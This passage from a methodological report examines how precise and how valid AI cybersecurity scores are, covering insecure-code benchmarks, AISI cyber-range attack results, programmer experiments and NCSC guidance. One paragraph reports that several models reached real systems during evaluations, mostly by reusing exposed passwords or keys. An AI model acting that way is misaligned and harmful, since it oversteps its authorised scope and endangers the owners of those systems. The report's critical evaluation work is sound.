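Asking for more answers to each prompt helps less than one might expect. Say that a test has *N* tasks with *r* attempts at each, and that *p* is the chance of a flagged answer, which differs from task to task. The variance of the average rate is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p(1-p)\big)}{r}\right]$$

Repeating each prompt reduces the error from variation between answers to the same prompt, but not the error from variation between prompts. If every prompt had a 40% chance of a flagged answer, collecting ten answers per prompt would cut the margin of error from 7.8 percentage points to 2.5. If instead the model always failed on 40% of the prompts and never on the others, ten answers per prompt would cost ten times as much and leave the margin at 7.8 points. Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes. In a study of the Claude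 models, Surikov ran 26 prompts repeatedly, and the margin on each model's rate could be as wide as 19 points. Comparisons between the models are more precise because they all answered the same prompts.

When models in CASE-Bench saw only the file they had to complete, 12.6% of the 2,610 programs were correct and secure. Treating the programs as independent would give a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues instead calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 51 projects from which the tasks came, because tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other. Their interval runs from 9.3% to 16.2%, which is nearly three times as wide and about what 350 independent programs would give.

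Before the analysis, the team decided that a difference of three points would be important in practice, but the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about twice that. Halving the detectable difference would take roughly four times as many tasks, from four times as many projects. Running the existing tasks more times would be far easier but would help much less, so precision is limited mainly by the cost of building new tasks.

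These margins cover only the sampling error from the choice of prompts. They are valid only if the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, and LLMSecEval's prompts are not. A larger set with the same bias towards flaws that CodeQL can find would narrow the margins without reducing the bias.

### Ten or twelve runs on one network

Interactive tests usually have far fewer runs than fixed-prompt tests. AISI made ten attempts per model at The Last Ones. The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable with so few attempts, but exact limits can be calculated instead. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely.

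| Result | Success rates compatible with it (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

For twelve successes in twelve attempts, the lower limit is the value of *p* for which *p*¹² = 0.025, about 0.74. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore shows that it usually succeeds there, but is still compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Ten failures in ten attempts would likewise be compatible with a success rate of almost a third.

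These wide intervals make it hard to compare models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with "just 3 of 10" for the earlier one. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a range that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence of progress. Average steps completed can be more informative than a count of full solutions, because every run contributes a number between 0 and 32. AISI publishes these averages along with the highest and lowest run. The spread between those two runs shows how much results vary, but it isn't a confidence interval, which would narrow as testers add runs while the spread tends to widen.

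All of these intervals measure success on one network, Zero Energy. In the variance formula above, it has *r* = 12 but *N* = 1, so the runs give no information about how much success varies between networks. GPT-6.2 Astra might break into nearly every network of this kind, or only into those that share some weakness with Zero Energy. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be expected in either case. All twelve runs also started with the same misconfigured router, so any help it gave contributed to every success. GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes don't solve this problem, because they were on the same network.

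Testing the model on other networks would help, but building enough of them would be slow. Twelve successes on twelve different networks, drawn at random from a larger group, would show only that the model can be expected to succeed in at least 74% of attempts across that group. One team building the networks one after another, at five months each, would need five years.

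## Whether scores predict security outside the test

More runs on more networks would give a better estimate of how often a model succeeds in tests like Zero Energy. But most people who read a security score want to predict whether programmers who use the model will write safer software, or whether attackers who use it will break into more systems. The most direct check would be to compare what happens when people use several models with known scores for real work.

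### Experiments with programmers

Early experiments compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who did not. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 produced code for analysis. Students with the assistant could edit or reject its suggestions, whereas the model wrote alone in the earlier study, also led by Hammond Pearce, that found weaknesses in about 40% of Copilot's programs.

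Students with access to Codex, OpenAI's code model, produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. The team concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks. This slightly overstates the result, which is consistent with a small increase.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their 47 participants, mostly students, had up to two hours for a set of short tasks. All could search the web, and 33 could also use Codex. The team dropped one task because its wording was too vague. The table shows how many answers to the other five were fully secure, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

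| Task | With Codex | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 7 of 33 | 6 of 14 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 4 of 33 | 4 of 14 |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 | 7 of 14 |
| Format a number as text (C) | 7 of 33 | 2 of 14 |

Overall, 19% of answers were secure with Codex and 31% without it. Some of the secure answers did not work. The gap is wider for answers that were both secure and fully correct, at 11% with Codex and 27% without it. On the database task, 12 people with Codex wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with one person without it.

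The evidence for an overall effect is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In a regression that pools the tasks and adjusts for participants' backgrounds, using Codex multiplied the estimated odds of a secure answer by about 0.53 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). This suggests that Codex made answers less secure, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. On every task, participants with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did.

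The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. The students in *Lost at C* wrote only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear difference. In Perry and colleagues' C task, Codex often answered in the wrong language, and no participant copied its output directly. Both results are now mostly of historical interest because Codex is long obsolete.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot (running GPT-4o) and one without any AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission, through Google's OAuth system. The researchers told all the developers that they would judge the code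 on security as well as function.

On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the Copilot group took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But none of the programs reviewed for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection code checked that the server's name matched its certificate.

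No program was fully secure, so the experiment couldn't show a difference in the share of secure programs. It could only compare particular mistakes, and those differences were small. Copilot doubled the number of working programs for the Gmail task, all of them insecure, so a tool can increase the amount of insecure software in use without making the average program less secure.

This result also shows why fixed-prompt scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. A model's vulnerability rate doesn't by itself show whether using the model adds risk. In an earlier study by Mousavi's team, about 70% of the programs ChatGPT wrote from predefined prompts misused a security interface, but every program that the professionals wrote without AI also contained at least one such mistake. The tasks differed, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT is safer than a professional.

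The prompts in LLMSecEval and similar benchmarks rarely mention security, and the experiment suggests that this is realistic. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and five others copied a phrase about it from the task description. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone asks for them.

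A reminder helped with some mistakes. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot in the saved chats to review the code against "security best practices", it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol. It added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases, and it never addressed three of the omissions in the Gmail task.

These experiments don't test whether developers write safer code with better-scoring assistants, because each used only one assistant. A study could test this by randomly assigning developers to assistants with different scores and checking whether the security of the finished programs follows the same ranking. The rankings may not match, because developers edit the assistant's output. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 87% of secure answers involved significant edits to that output.

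### AI-written code in public repositories

Public repositories contain code from ordinary projects rather than experiments, but it is hard to tell which parts a model wrote. Some developers mention the tool in a comment, and some coding agents add a line naming themselves as co-author when they save a change. Researchers can search for these labels, but they will miss code that a developer accepted from an autocomplete tool or pasted from a chatbot without saying so, and will wrongly group it with human-written code. A label can also stay in place after a person has rewritten most of the code. Software that classifies code by its style doesn't need labels, but it also makes mistakes.

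In a study cited by Mousavi and colleagues, Fu and colleagues examined code snippets from GitHub projects that were written with Copilot, CodeWhisperer and Codeium. About 30% of the snippets had security weaknesses, of 43 types. The similarity to the 40% in Pearce's Copilot study is probably a coincidence, because Pearce's team chose situations likely to bring out a weakness, while the GitHub snippets came from whatever people were building. The two figures could be close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

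Studies of many repositories usually have to rely on scanners, since getting thousands of unrelated programs to run would be impractical. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static analysis tools and found that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable. CASE-Bench's much higher figure of 87% comes from places with a known vulnerability, so researchers can't use it to estimate how many alarms in ordinary repositories are exploitable flaws.

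CVE records avoid part of this problem because each describes a vulnerability in a real product, but they don't normally identify who or what wrote the faulty code. To find out, a researcher has to locate the fix, trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced the flaw, and look for an AI label on that change. This fails if the project is closed-source or its history is incomplete. It also leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, which is a particular problem for code written in the past year.

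Even a perfect count would not give a rate. Suppose researchers trace 500 vulnerabilities and find that AI wrote the faulty code in 50 cases and people wrote it in 450. The comparison they need is

$$\frac{v_{\text{AI}}/c_{\text{AI}}}{v_{\text{human}}/c_{\text{human}}}$$

where *v* is the number of vulnerabilities and *c* is the amount of code from each source. If AI wrote 10% of the code, the two rates are equal. If it wrote 5%, AI code is about twice as likely to be vulnerable, and if it wrote half, AI code has one ninth of the human rate. The same 50 cases are compatible with all three conclusions. *Lost at C* has a similar gap. In the group with Codex, 63% of the bugs came from code that people wrote and 36% from suggestions they accepted, but these shares mean little without knowing how much of the code came from each source.

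Changes over time in the number of CVEs linked to AI are also hard to interpret. The number would rise if models wrote more code of the same quality or if people searched harder for flaws. Models have made searching much easier. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026.

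### Real vulnerabilities and real attacks

Many doubts about interactive tests don't apply when a model finds a previously unknown flaw in real software. Nobody planted the flaw, so the model can't have stumbled on a flag or copied a published solution. The best evidence is a finding that the software's maintainers have confirmed, because a model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

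The UK government used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own services. *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login or run code on a server. All the critical weaknesses have since been fixed, which is good evidence that they were real. But the 407 findings are not a count of new, confirmed vulnerabilities, since staff already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place.

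The trial broadly supports the interactive results, since it shows that models can find serious flaws in systems people depend on. It is much weaker evidence about how well a model works without help, because people decided which services to examine and how to organise the search. One department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude, and another set-up included a triage stage to check whether findings were viable.

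A count of confirmed vulnerabilities leaves out the false alarms rejected during triage. If a team confirms 40 vulnerabilities from 50 candidates the model suggested, the model was accurate enough to be useful almost by itself, but if it suggested 5,000, much of the work was rejecting the other 4,960. Teams are also more likely to publish successful searches than failed ones. The results can't show that models with higher scores find more vulnerabilities unless several models search the same software with the same help.

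Finding flaws also doesn't necessarily improve security. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that searching for vulnerabilities can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for prioritising and fixing the ones it finds.

Security evaluations have unintentionally produced some evidence about real attacks. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such evaluations. The skills these tests measure can therefore work outside them. But in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, so the incidents provide little evidence about the advanced skills needed for top scores on ExploitBench.

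Deliberate attacks rose later than the test scores might suggest. Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones by April, but in September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

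Attackers thus don't necessarily use the models with the best scores, since price and access matter too. An attacker who can get in through an unpatched server doesn't need a model that can defeat a hardened network. The delay might reflect the time open models take to catch up with the leading ones, but a single rise, described without figures, isn't enough evidence to establish that.

### Whether the two kinds of score rise together

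A model that writes secure code when given a fixed prompt might also tend to do well in interactive security tests. Checking this requires running the same models on both kinds of test and calculating the correlation. Scores taken from published papers can't replace this experiment.

The first problem is that few models have been tested with both fixed prompts and interactive environments. AISI has published Zero Energy results for only three models, all made by OpenAI, though it expects to test other developers' models. Tests can also use different versions of similarly named models. DUALGAUGE, which measures whether code is correct and secure, tested GPT-5.4, while ExploitBench tested GPT-5.5.

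Even when both kinds of test cover the same models, the models' ranking can depend on the set-up. Adding reminders to ExploitBench's scaffold reversed the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at one stage, and self-review moved GPT-4 from worst to best of three models on LLMSecEval's prompts. The correlation between the two kinds of score could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which set-ups are chosen. Token budgets are another source of variation.

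Testing only a few models would also leave the answer very uncertain. Suppose a careful study tested six models and found a correlation of 0.6. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.4 to 0.95, which includes both a moderate negative relationship and a nearly perfect positive one.

Testing models from several generations would make the sample larger, but newer models are generally better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests may rise together. The correlation could then be high even if, among models released at about the same time, those best at attacking were no better than the others at writing secure code. A developer choosing between two current models needs to know how the scores are related within one generation.

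A high correlation between benchmarks would not show that either predicts security in real use. Scores on both might depend on the same general programming ability, while the safety of real software depends more on whether anyone reviews the code or installs the patches.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

Governments can't wait for a study that settles whether scores predict security outside the test. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC had helped review the range's design, so it knew the test well but was not an independent judge of it.

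According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. The agency adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

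The claim about company networks goes beyond the test, which covered only one network. The implicit argument is that many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy, so a model that can break into Zero Energy should be able to break into some of them. That is reasonable, but some real networks have staff watching for intruders, which Zero Energy did not. Zorz also quotes AISI's observation that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. The models only had to recover the password hash of one administrator account, so the test did not show whether they could keep their access or do damage afterwards.

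The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable attacking ability during 2027. This forecast also depends on AISI's work, which suggests that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. Counting from November 2026, when the newest of the tested models came out, open-weight models would match it between March and May 2027. The forecast assumes that the lag stays the same and applies to long attacks as well as shorter tasks.

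The advice itself can rest on much less precise evidence. The NCSC tells organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, replace old systems that they can't patch or monitor, and patch exposed systems within hours instead of days. It also says that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if Zero Energy overstated what models can do, because attackers were already using AI to exploit known weaknesses. Patching within hours is the most demanding measure for many organisations. The case for it depends more on how quickly attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, which Zero Energy did not measure.
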